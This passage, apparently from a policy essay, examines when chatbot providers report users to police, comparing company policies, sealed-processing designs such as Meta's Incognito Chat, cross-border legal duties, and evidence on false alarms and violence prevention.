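| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not stated | Inputs, outputs and actions, among other things |
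| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Not stated | "Personal information" |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, protection of property and other situations | Not stated | "Information" |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated | "Limited information", which can include content |
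| xAI | Rights, property and anyone's personal safety | Not stated | Inputs and outputs |

Of the six providers, only OpenAI limited referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, and only OpenAI stated that people make the decision. The first finding depends on which OpenAI document takes precedence. Its April 2026 safety notice is narrow, but the privacy policy it updated in September is broad, and neither states which prevails. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice, which deals specifically with referrals. If the privacy policy prevails, none of the six limited referrals in this way.

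They also credited OpenAI with being the only company that keeps self-harm cases from the police, based on a notice from August 2025. Three weeks later, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. So the exclusion does not seem to cover users under 18.

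The remaining findings hold on either reading. None of the six companies required an identifiable target, disclosed the deciding facts or promised to tell users after reporting them on its own initiative. Five of the six do promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government requests their data. Google and Meta add that they will do so later if an emergency delayed the notice.

No document mentions different criteria for different countries, although the law differs greatly between them. However, the study used OpenAI's American privacy policy and a version of Meta's AI terms that does not apply in the EU or the UK, so documents for European users may contain more. It also covered only the published documents of American companies. The evaluators wrote the evaluation criteria and worked from shared guidelines, so their 83 per cent agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently,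 but not that the guidelines are right.

Companies have reasons to be vague about when they alert the police, since they cannot foresee every danger and a plaintiff could hold them to a precise rule. But OpenAI and Meta describe quite precisely when they alert a user's trusted contact or a teenager's parents, so they could presumably do the same for alerts to the police. Publishing the factors might teach a careful attacker what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues would limit that risk by keeping the detection method secret.

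They also think that clear criteria would make users less afraid to ask for help. They cite evidence about government surveillance. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, people read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects and made fewer searches they thought might interest the authorities. Chatbot users may be less cautious. Those in the survey by Tran and colleagues doubted their conversations would stay private, yet 47 per cent had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

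### Would a narrow rule have missed Tumbler Ridge?

The obvious criticism of narrow conditions is that OpenAI applied some in June 2025, and eight people later died. The company found no credible and imminent plan, so it only closed the account. Cheon and colleagues recommend similar steps when a worrying conversation does not meet their conditions: warning the user, restricting the account or pointing the user to counselling.

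Proponents of confidentiality would allow an exception for concrete preparation. A company may report a user who has set no date and named no target if the conversation clearly shows means and preparations, such as a weapon or a visit to scout a location. A human reviewer must also confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out, and the company must have published the exception in advance.

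The exception would have allowed a report on the Tumbler Ridge account if the killer described getting a gun for an attack, but not if she wrote only violent scenes. The conversations that a judge has ordered released on 8 December may not settle the question, because the order excludes those about weapons and explosives, which are the most likely to contain any evidence of preparation.

OpenAI has since adopted looser criteria than the exception. It may now report a user who has not explicitly discussed the target, means or timing of an attack, whereas Cheon and colleagues want clear evidence of means. They worry that OpenAI's version leads towards reporting people for what they might do. OpenAI's version would lead to reports on more killers who reveal little, but also on more people who were never going to hurt anyone. No company publishes its error rate, so the number of each is unknown.

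The exception fits American law reasonably well, because the Stored Communications Act requires a good-faith belief in an emergency but not a specific date. It fits European law less well because, if chatbots count as hosting services, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a report on mere suspicion. A company that waited for clear evidence of means could then break EU law by following the rule that protects its American users. Cheon and colleagues accept that a reporting statute overrides their conditions.

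### Safeguards for a compulsory system

Lawmakers could also write confidentiality into a reporting duty. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), an Institute for Law & AI commentary, considers compulsory monitoring for catastrophic misuse, meaning attempts to build biological weapons or to hack critical infrastructure. American banks already keep records for the government, a system the Supreme Court upheld in 1974 partly because the authorities needed legal process to see the records.

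Chatbot conversations reveal much more than bank records, so courts might demand more protection for them. The commentary suggests these safeguards:

- Software would scan only for signs of catastrophic misuse that the law had defined in advance.
- Companies could not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would delete the collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
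- Police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across another crime.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not spread to other purposes.
- Users could sue over improper access or sharing.

De Mello Barreto concedes that such extensive safeguards may be unnecessary. They also would not have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case, because a shooting is not catastrophic misuse in this sense. The safeguards are stricter about later use than Cheon and colleagues, who would let prosecutors use a referred conversation as evidence of other crimes.

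The right to sue conflicts with the immunity that banks have and that supporters of a reporting duty want for chatbot companies. Without immunity, a company could be sued for wrongly reporting someone or for wrongly staying silent. That risk would encourage companies to take care with both decisions, but it would also give them another reason not to look at conversations at all.

### Canada's privacy regulator and the fear of over-reporting

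Privacy regulators have concentrated on what companies collect and what the state can demand. Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law by collecting too much personal information when it first trained ChatGPT (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). OpenAI agreed to changes. In November Dufresne asked Parliament to limit what the authorities could obtain through a new production order in Bill C-22, the government's lawful access bill (Bronskill, 2026, *Privacy commissioner calls for new curbs on government's 'lawful access' bill*). His recommendations rest on "proportionality and necessity", according to Nichols (2026), *Privacy commissioner says Bill C-22 must change to protect Canadians*. Applying those principles to referrals would lead to something like the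 sixth condition, under which a company sends no more than it must.

His office may not be the one to apply them. Another bill, C-36, would move enforcement of privacy law for businesses to the new Digital Safety Commission, according to *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign page against the change by the digital rights group OpenMedia. Under Bill C-34, the same Commission would issue the guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the police. Companies would benefit from having one regulator to ask, but users would have to take complaints about wrongful reports to the body whose guidelines had encouraged them.

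Civil-liberties groups expect Bill C-34 to produce too many reports to police. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that unclear duties and heavy penalties will push companies to send police false positives "out of an abundance of caution". Police could then read conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. In a longer report, the Justice Centre (2026) predicts that companies will censor their chatbots for the same reason.

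Neilson suggests that a "crisis intervention service" could include the RCMP, but the bill would have the chatbot direct the user to such a service, which does not involve sending anyone the conversation. The bill also does not require providers to search for harmful content or set criteria for notifying the police. Providers do face pressure to over-report, but more of it probably comes from the 41 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and from the guidelines that a plaintiff could quote than from the bill. De Mello Barreto also blames vague law for over-compliance but draws the opposite conclusion, that clear rules on monitoring could leave users with more privacy than they have now.

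### An "AI privilege"

Altman argues that the law, not just company policy, should protect conversations with AI as it protects those with a doctor or a lawyer. Chatbot conversations have no privilege, which is a rule of evidence that lets someone keep a communication out of court. Newman (2026), in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*, reports that the Canadian shooting and the French raid have stirred up discussion of the idea of an AI privilege.

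A privilege would still allow emergency referrals. Altman's version has exceptions for threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and dangers to society such as a massive cyberattack, which OpenAI might escalate to human reviewers. The privilege would mainly stop courts and opposing lawyers from obtaining conversations, as the New York Times did in its copyright suit. That would protect OpenAI's users and also help OpenAI considerably when it is sued.

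The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* sets out the objections to a privilege for chatbot conversations. Existing privileges protect relationships with professionals who owe a duty of confidentiality, and chatbot companies owe no comparable duty. Diaries and conversations with friends can be just as intimate, yet courts can order people to disclose them. A broad privilege would also let people hide ordinary business documents by running them through a chatbot.

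American courts have so far dealt with the narrower question of whether the law protects material that someone prepares with an AI tool for a lawsuit. In United States v. Heppner, a court refused to protect exchanges that a defendant who had a lawyer held with Claude on his own. In Warner v. Gilbarco and Morgan v. V2X, courts protected the work of people representing themselves.

Others have proposed narrower protections. The privacy scholar Peter Swire would consider a privilege only where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) looks at AI companions, whose users might one day claim the privilege that spouses have, and suggests protecting the records because they are sensitive. Swire's rule would be easier to apply, but it would leave out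 most people who confide in general-purpose chatbots. Neither proposal would help much across borders, since an American privilege would not bind a French judge.

The hardest objection is that it is difficult to justify hiding a conversation from a court while the company uses it for training or advertising. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by ChatGPT users who allege that outside contractors read conversations without their consent. The International Center for Law & Economics concludes that a credible privilege might require companies to be legally forbidden, or technically unable, to read protected conversations. If companies were technically unable to read them, the exception for threats to life could not work, because no reviewer would see the threat.

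## The case for services whose provider cannot read the conversations

Some privacy advocates accept the loss of the emergency exception because they think a company that holds readable conversations will always face conflicting demands from several governments, however carefully it words its policy. They see holding nothing readable as the surest way to avoid this conflict. Barczentewicz, in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, argues that a provider should be able to show that it could not break its promise of confidentiality even if compelled. He hopes courts would then treat conversations with AI more like private reflection than like business records.

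### How a sealed chat works

WhatsApp cannot read messages between two people because only their phones hold the keys, an arrangement called end-to-end encryption. A chatbot's language model is too large to run on a phone, so a computer in a data centre has to read the question to answer it. Apple, in 2024, and then Meta dealt with this by letting only a sealed processor, called a trusted execution environment, read the question. The processor sits in the company's own data centre, but its hardware shuts out the rest of the server and the company's administrators.

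Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes the steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay sees the phone's IP address but not the message, while Meta's gateway sees neither.
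3. The sealed processor sends an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the code it is running. The phone checks it against a log of approved versions kept by a third company, Cloudflare. If the check fails, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a key that only it and the sealed processor hold.
5. The processor decrypts the question, the model answers, and the encrypted answer goes back to the phone. The processor keeps no copy, so the phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again with each new question.

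The attestation can only reveal changes to the files it measures. The security firm Trail of Bits found that Meta's system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). A malicious insider could have used them to run code that recorded messages, and phones would still have accepted the attestation. According to Christakis and Swire's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed all eight before launch. Meta now says it measures every outside file that matters for security.

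Barczentewicz notes two other weaknesses. The connections between the graphics chips are not encrypted, and AMD, which makes the main processor, does not promise protection against some attacks that infer data from the hardware's behaviour. Meta also keeps the model and its standing instructions private, so outside researchers cannot inspect them. Meta's claim that nobody can read the conversations is therefore too absolute, but reading one would take a sophisticated attack, whereas an ordinary provider can look up its users' conversations.

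### What Meta can still see

Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its separate AI app on 13 May 2026. At launch it handled only text, and by default a conversation disappears from the phone when the user leaves it. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) contrasts Incognito Chat with other companies' incognito modes, which hide a conversation from the user's history but not from the provider. ChatGPT's temporary chats, for example, stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days.

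WhatsApp can see that an account used its private Meta AI chats, according to WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. Some features that keep the provider from reading conversations may still reveal the user's IP address. A paid service would also hold billing records.

Web search, which is on by default but which users can turn off, is the largest leak. When the model needs current information, it sends a search query in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, and does not attach the user's identity. But a query can itself identify someone, for instance if the user asks about a named neighbour.

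Safety software runs inside the sealed processor and reads everything. It can refuse a request or, after repeated attempts to get round the rules, temporarily block the user. The model can also direct someone in crisis to help. None of this alerts anyone at Meta. The company has hidden the amount of data passing to its safety software, because that could reveal the result of the safety check. Staff can read a conversation only if the user reports it, and someone planning a murder is unlikely to do that.

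Meta could have programmed the processor to send flagged messages to its reviewers, but Barczentewicz thinks it was right not to. Any message that left the processor would be readable again and exposed to subpoenas, hackers and dishonest employees. Users also could not know in advance which messages would be sent, because a classifier's results change with phrasing and with each update.

### Two designs that keep an alarm

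In the first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (March 2026), Christakis proposed *Sealed Mode*, a clearly labelled section of a chatbot for sensitive subjects, starting with health. The provider could not use these conversations for training or advertising and would delete them quickly. Users could keep a health profile there that the rest of the service would not have access to. To discourage people from using the section as a hiding place, the chatbot would decline questions on other subjects.

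Sealed Mode would still let software check for an imminent threat of self-harm or certain kinds of abuse, and in rare cases, under written criteria, a person could read the conversation. Christakis and Swire call Incognito Chat the first real deployment of this kind of architecture, but Meta went further than the proposal on this point. Under Sealed Mode, a provider might still have read the Tumbler Ridge killer's messages and then had to decide whether to call the police.

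OpenAI's version is for businesses that build on its models. Eligible customers can already have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. With this setting, its safety software could check only one exchange at a time. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to find patterns across related exchanges. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) gives the example of someone who spreads requests for malware over several conversations.

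The conversations stay on the customer's computers. An option still under development in August would store them on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. The customer can choose to share the content, for example to appeal against a suspension. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review and report.

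When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, nobody outside the company could yet check how it worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI promised a technical white paper in September. Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers who wanted its strongest models, Fable 5 or Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports.

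| Design | What the provider can read | What else it receives | Can an alarm reach its staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Web search queries, without the user's identity | The fact that an account used the feature | Only if the user reports the exchange |
| Sealed Mode (proposal) | Conversations escalated under strict criteria | Short-lived security logs | Yes, in rare cases |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Images flagged as child abuse material; anything the customer shares | Category and severity of each alert | Yes, but without the conversation |

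OpenAI's alarm could support closing an account, but it would be of little use to the police, who would need to know who was in danger. The customer would hold the conversations and have to judge the threat. A small company running a counselling app on OpenAI's model would probably have to do this without trained reviewers. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI has announced plans for encryption there too, but with human review of serious threats.

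### Threats nobody sees and evidence nobody has

The most serious objection to the sealed design is that no one at the provider can act on a threat. Had the Tumbler Ridge killer used a chatbot like Incognito Chat, software might have refused some of her requests, but no employee could have recommended calling the police. Christakis and Swire also list predictable cases where refusals fail, such as ambiguous requests, violence presented as fiction and plans built up over many messages. A careful attacker may choose the sealed service because the provider cannot report them.

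Supporters reply that the police have more evidence from other sources than ever before. Swire and two co-authors point to location records, device data, facial recognition and cloud backups. This evidence answers the complaint that investigators can no longer see what suspects are doing, but it does little to help them find a suspect nobody has noticed.

Supporters can argue that a determined attacker can already avoid review by running a freely available model on their own computer, so scanning mainly catches people who are careless or want to be noticed. Those people would be less likely to seek out a service whose provider cannot read conversations, unless it became the default. Supporters can also argue that someone who fears exposure may never mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that could have pointed them to help. Nobody has measured how many people either effect would save or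 endanger.

Courts would also lose evidence. The Tumbler Ridge families are relying on conversations that OpenAI kept. With Incognito Chat, the only copy might have been on the killer's phone, where it would have disappeared by default. An innocent user would likewise lack a record to prove that an alarming sentence came from a short story. WhatsApp lets users record and export their exchanges with the sealed system, but the setting is off by default.

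Companies have a self-interested reason to favor services whose conversations they cannot read. Lawsuits over chatbots often depend on what the provider knew, and Christakis and Swire observe that the more carefully a company monitors its users, the more evidence it creates against itself. A provider that cannot read the conversations has almost no such evidence to disclose. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous, so a trial would focus on how the company designed and tested the chatbot's refusals rather than on what its reviewers saw.

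That seems a fair place to put the responsibility. A company that sells a chatbot has less excuse for ignorance than a messaging service such as WhatsApp, because its own model writes half of each conversation, as Meta's does in incognito chats.

### Britain's order to Apple

Governments may also forbid this design or demand a way around it. Apple's dispute with Britain concerns backups, but it shows that one state can make such demands of a service that works the same way everywhere.

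Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that encrypts a customer's iCloud data, including phone backups, so that Apple has no key. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties group, describes these notices as secret orders that make a company change its service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. According to FIPR (2025), a British internet-policy think tank, the law bars companies from revealing that they have received one, even to the US Congress. The Washington Post made Apple's notice public in February.

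The order covered Apple's customers worldwide, so Apple could not obey it for British users alone. Apple refused to build a way in. It stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* quotes a company statement: "We have never built a backdoor or master key to any of our products." The tribunal refused WhatsApp's request to join the case.

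The US government objected, and Britain withdrew the worldwide demand in 2025. In early September the Home Office issued another order, limited to British users' data, according to Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple’s encrypted cloud storage* (2025). EFF (2025) considered it no better than the first. The tribunal dismissed Apple's original case, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In July 2026 Apple filed a second complaint, against the narrower order, according to CyberInsider, a security news site. As of early August, the latest public step in the case was a notice to Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International.

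So far, Britain has not obtained a worldwide change, but its residents have lost a protection that Apple's customers elsewhere can still choose. Meta could respond to a similar order by withdrawing Incognito Chat in Britain, which would leave users there with chats that Meta can read.

Such an order would be harder to carry out for the sealed chat than for backups. Meta stores no past conversations to unlock, so it could only begin recording new ones. To do that, it would have to change the code in the sealed processor, and phones would reject the new version unless Meta added it to the outside log, where researchers might notice it. The weak point is the WhatsApp app, which Meta writes and which both reads each message before encrypting it and checks the processor's code. A government could order Meta to change the app instead.

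Meta might also give up the design for its own reasons. On 8 May 2026, five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages. Meta said few people used the feature, though some observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

### Which duties remain

Sealing a chat changes the facts to which the law applies, and most of the legal duties stay in force.

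| Duty | Effect of the sealed design |
|---|---|
| Obeying warrants and production orders | Remains for account data and times of use; the provider has no conversation to produce |
| Preserving data for police or a court | Remains for the same records |
| Reporting child abuse material, suspected threats to life or terrorism | Remains, but rarely applies, because it depends on what the provider knows |
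| Warning a victim, if American courts extend the therapist's duty | Largely disappears; claims about the product's design remain |
| Intervening in a crisis, as Canada's Bill C-34 would require | Remains, and software inside the sealed processor can do it |
| Having a legal basis, explaining the processing and keeping it secure under the GDPR | Remains |
| Respecting European and Chinese blocking rules | Remains for account data |

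The GDPR duties remain because the EU's Court of Justice has held that a company can be a controller without being able to see the data. Meta decides why and how the sealed processor handles a question, even though its staff cannot read the question. But Meta's position is much easier because it cannot unlawfully pass the contents to the FBI or keep them for too long.

In the United States, this design might strengthen the user's protection. A provider that cannot read conversations has a good argument that the reasoning which put Snap and Meta outside the Stored Communications Act does not apply to it. If the act covers the provider, it also limits when the provider can voluntarily give account records to American authorities.

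The conflict between jurisdictions is therefore limited to account data. If the man in Lyon suspected of extorting money from a California hospital had used a sealed chat, American investigators with a warrant could obtain his phone number and perhaps the times he used the feature. The provider could still breach European law by handing over these records, which may be the most useful ones for police trying to identify a suspect.

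## Does reporting to the police prevent violence?

A provider that cannot read conversations cannot warn the police about them. How much this matters depends on how often a warning would stop an attack and how often it would send officers to someone harmless. Supporters of a reporting duty and supporters of confidentiality disagree about these rates at least as much as about the law. Nobody has measured either rate for chatbots, so the evidence has to come from therapy, banking, gun laws and the reporting of child abuse images.

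### A worked example

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The other figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and one in 10 million, or 90 people, is planning an attack. A classifier, software that sorts conversations into dangerous and harmless ones, flags 90 per cent of the people planning attacks and 0.01 per cent of everyone else, which gives 81 correct flags and about 90,000 false ones. Human reviewers then pass on 80 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones to the police. The police receive about 4,565 reports, of which about 65, or one in 70, concern someone planning an attack.

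The classifier is 9,000 times as likely to flag a user who is planning an attack as one who isn't, and the reviewers are 16 times as likely to pass on a correct flag as a false one. Together they multiply the odds that a user is planning an attack by 144,000. But those odds start at one in 10 million, so among users whose flags are passed on, about one is planning an attack for every 69 who are not.

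Changing one figure at a time shows which matters most:

| Change | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 4,500 | 1.4% |
| The classifier catches every planner | 72 | 4,500 | 1.6% |
| Reviewers pass on every correct flag | 81 | 4,500 | 1.8% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.001% instead of 0.01% | 65 | 450 | 12.6% |
| Reviewers pass on 0.5% of false flags instead of 5% | 65 | 450 | 12.6% |
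| Planners are ten times as common | 648 | 4,500 | 12.6% |

A provider can greatly increase the share of its reports that are correct by reporting fewer harmless people, whether through better software or better reviewers. Catching more of the dangerous people hardly changes that share. The number of users planning violence matters just as much as the rate of false reports, but a provider does not know that number and cannot control it.

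Suppose that these figures cover three months, and that the provider sends the police only about 200 reports in that time. At most 90 of them can be correct. If the reviewers still pass on 65 planners, they pass on only 135 of the 90,000 false flags, one thirty-third as many as in the example, and about a third of the reports are correct. If instead the share of correct reports stays at 1.4 per cent, the 200 reports include about three planners and miss the other 87. Without knowing what the police found, an outsider can't tell whether a low number of referrals comes from a careful company or from one that misses nearly every planner.

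The example leaves out the benefit of reporting someone who has no plan, which understates the value of reports. The Strasbourg man, for instance, got psychiatric treatment after his arrest, though against his will. The example also assumes that everyone planning an attack tells the chatbot about it, so it overstates how many attacks reporting could prevent.

Whether one correct report in 70 is acceptable depends on what the police do with the other 69. Many people would accept 69 short doorstep conversations to stop a school shooting, but fewer would accept 69 armed raids, especially since some people who plan attacks never carry them out.

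### How well software recognises a threat

Real systems work roughly like the example. After the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas, OpenAI created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where software alerts the company's investigators to worrying users, The Star reports. OpenAI has not published how often those alerts are right.

The best public figures on errors come from companies that look for child sexual abuse, and the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects them. Google compares files with known abuse images, and its reviewers rejected only 10 of 1,834 automatic matches in 2024. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, also looks for grooming, which requires judging what people write. Its moderators took no action on 20 per cent of automatically flagged cases in 2023 and 13 per cent in 2024.

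Yubo's task is closer to spotting a murder plan, and its error rate of 13 per cent is far lower than the 98.6 per cent in the worked example. Much of the difference is probably because adults soliciting children are much more common than people planning attacks. Yubo, a fairly small app, found 3,742 cases in the EU in 2024.

Meta reported an error rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024 by counting the items it restored after users appealed. That leaves out every wrongly accused user who did not appeal. A chatbot company that counted only successful complaints about police referrals could publish an equally low error rate, particularly if it never told users that it had reported them.

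Veiled statements are harder to interpret than explicit ones. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate way to predict suicide outside clinical settings. In pilot studies, language models responded well when users stated an intention to die but were inconsistent with vaguer remarks. When one user mentioned wondering about death lately, a model treated the comment as a philosophical question and offered no crisis line. Nearly a dozen American states now require companion chatbots to detect such remarks, and several call for "evidence-based methods" for doing so.

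Even trained readers disagree about these messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 labels such as "expresses suicidal thoughts", had a Google model apply them, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.566 against the humans, and the humans scored 0.613 against each other.

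The model was almost as consistent as the experts, but the experts weren't very consistent. Better models should miss fewer hints than the models in the pilot studies did, but a conversation may not reveal whether the user means what they write. One of the 19 users believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. A reviewer might well have reported that person as a danger to others, but the user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

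### What police do with a flood of reports

Child abuse reporting shows what happens when companies must send reports and police must sort through them. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people in the technology industry, law enforcement and civil society, and spent three days at the American clearinghouse that receives the reports. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises their findings.

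Besides receiving too many reports, police officers could not tell which to follow up. Two reports of a person uploading one illegal image could look the same, even though one would lead nowhere and the other to a child whom the uploader was still abusing. Some companies left important fields blank, or failed to tick the box for memes when they reported viral images that people had shared out of outrage or as a misguided joke. By the time officers asked for more information, the company had often deleted the material.

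Many of those interviewed nevertheless called the system enormously valuable because it leads to rescues and prosecutions. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several improvements since then. Congress has also extended the time that companies must keep reported material from 90 days to a year.

European police forces received 708,894 reports from companies and hotlines in 2024, according to the Commission. They have given some figures on how many reports are usable, but most countries did not say how many they could investigate.

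| Country, 2024 | Reports received | What came of them |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 | 106,353 concerned something criminal under German law; federal police passed about 16,000 cases to the states |
| Denmark | 10,918 | Police opened 2,097 cases |
| Sweden | 23,834 | Police gave no figure, but said that some reports did not concern crimes under Swedish law |

The German totals come from BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint release by the interior ministry, the federal police and the government's commissioner on child abuse. The figure of 16,000 cases comes from the head of the federal police, quoted in heise online's *Sexual abuse*. He also said 75 per cent of leads identify a suspect. The share of criminal reports was about the same in 2023, at 89,336 out of some 180,000, according to a Bundestag paper.

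Germany may be able to use more than 8 per cent of reports, because several reports often concern the same person and 16,000 cases may cover many more than 16,000 reports. But nearly half of the reports described nothing illegal in Germany, although American companies had sent them under American rules. Laws on threats also differ between countries, and they usually depend on context and intention, which are even harder for an officer in another country to judge than an image.

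Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, objects that the Commission cannot tie any specific number of convictions to the reports. This is a fair criticism of the statistics, but it does not show that the reports are useless, because several countries do not record which report led to which conviction.

Tim Marple's model for chatbot companies is the suspicious activity reports that banks file. These go through more human checks and still lead to few direct responses. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large American banks, found in a 2018 survey that its members had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At banks that kept track, the police followed up on a median of 4 per cent of reports.

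The lobby wants lighter rules, and its figure leaves out much of the use of banks' reports, because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that more than 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the reports in investigations over four years.

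Both findings can be true because investigators benefit from bank reports mostly by searching them once they have a suspect. This is useful against money laundering but nearly useless for preventing an imminent shooting. If chatbot companies filed millions of similar reports, the police would mainly gain a searchable archive of alarming conversations. The archive would provide little early warning, and civil-liberties groups would have good reason to object to it.

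Suicide alerts are more like chatbot referrals, because someone may act on them the same day. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's detection software had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook did not publish how many of them were in danger. Cheon and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Mason Marks that such software can lead to confrontations with police and unnecessary hospitalisation, but the warning is an argument about risk, not a count of cases.

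In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from schools in Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle scans what pupils write in their school accounts. Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be of no concern. More than 200 of the flagged incidents were homework. The officials were looking for a wide range of problems, most of them far more common than a planned killing, so a chatbot company looking only for people planning to kill should expect a larger share of false alarms. However, the school staff knew the pupils and could talk to them.

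### Does acting on a correct warning save lives?

Research on American "red flag" laws, which let a court temporarily take guns away from a person it finds dangerous, offers some support for reporting. Psychiatric News (2024) describes a study of Florida's 2018 law. Florida's rate of gun killings rose from 4.51 per 100,000 people in 2017 to 5.28 in 2021, while the rate in the comparison states rose from 4.50 to 6.85. The researchers estimated that Florida had 11 per cent fewer gun killings from 2019 to 2021 than it would have had without the law. They found no difference in suicides or in killings without guns.

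The study cannot prove that the law caused the difference. Florida passed the law together with a higher minimum age for buying rifles and money for armed guards in schools, and killings rose across the country during the pandemic for reasons that varied from place to place. Still, the difference appeared only in killings with guns, which is what one would expect if the law worked.

Other research found an effect on suicide instead. Kivisto and Phalen's *Effects of risk-based firearm seizure laws in Connecticut and Indiana* estimated that Indiana's law cut firearm suicides by 7.5 per cent over ten years. In Connecticut the estimated fall was 1.6 per cent just after the law passed and 13.7 per cent after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, when the police began to use the law much more. A rise in suicides by other means offset part of Connecticut's fall.

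Police can therefore probably act on a good warning, at least where the law gives them a specific power and a judge checks the evidence. In Florida, police officers ask the court for the order, and most have met the person or someone who knows them. A chatbot referral may contain only three messages and an address, so it would help most as the start of an ordinary inquiry, in which officers talk to the family and find out whether there is a gun.

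### Duty-to-warn laws and the homicide rate

Research on therapists provides evidence against compulsory reporting. After the Tarasoff ruling of 1976, many American states passed laws at different times requiring therapists to warn potential victims. Edwards (2014) used the differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect on homicide in *Doing Their Duty*, and found that mandatory laws raised the rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. If that is right, the laws caused hundreds of additional homicides a year.

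*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011), a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of this work, sets out the method. It compares each state before and after its law, using data from 1981 to 2003, and removes nationwide trends. It separates states that require a warning from those that only permit one. The homicide figures come from death certificates. As a check, Edwards also used police records, excluding killings by strangers because therapists need to warn only about victims they can identify. The model controls for unemployment, alcohol taxes, police spending, suicide rates and many other factors.

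Edwards also tested for an effect on car theft, larceny and robbery, which the laws should not change, and found none. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects a general rise in crime.

There are several reasons for caution:

- The estimate moved. A working paper of January 2010 put the increase at 9.5 per cent, according to the abstract reposted by Behar (2010), in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*. A year later it was 5 per cent.
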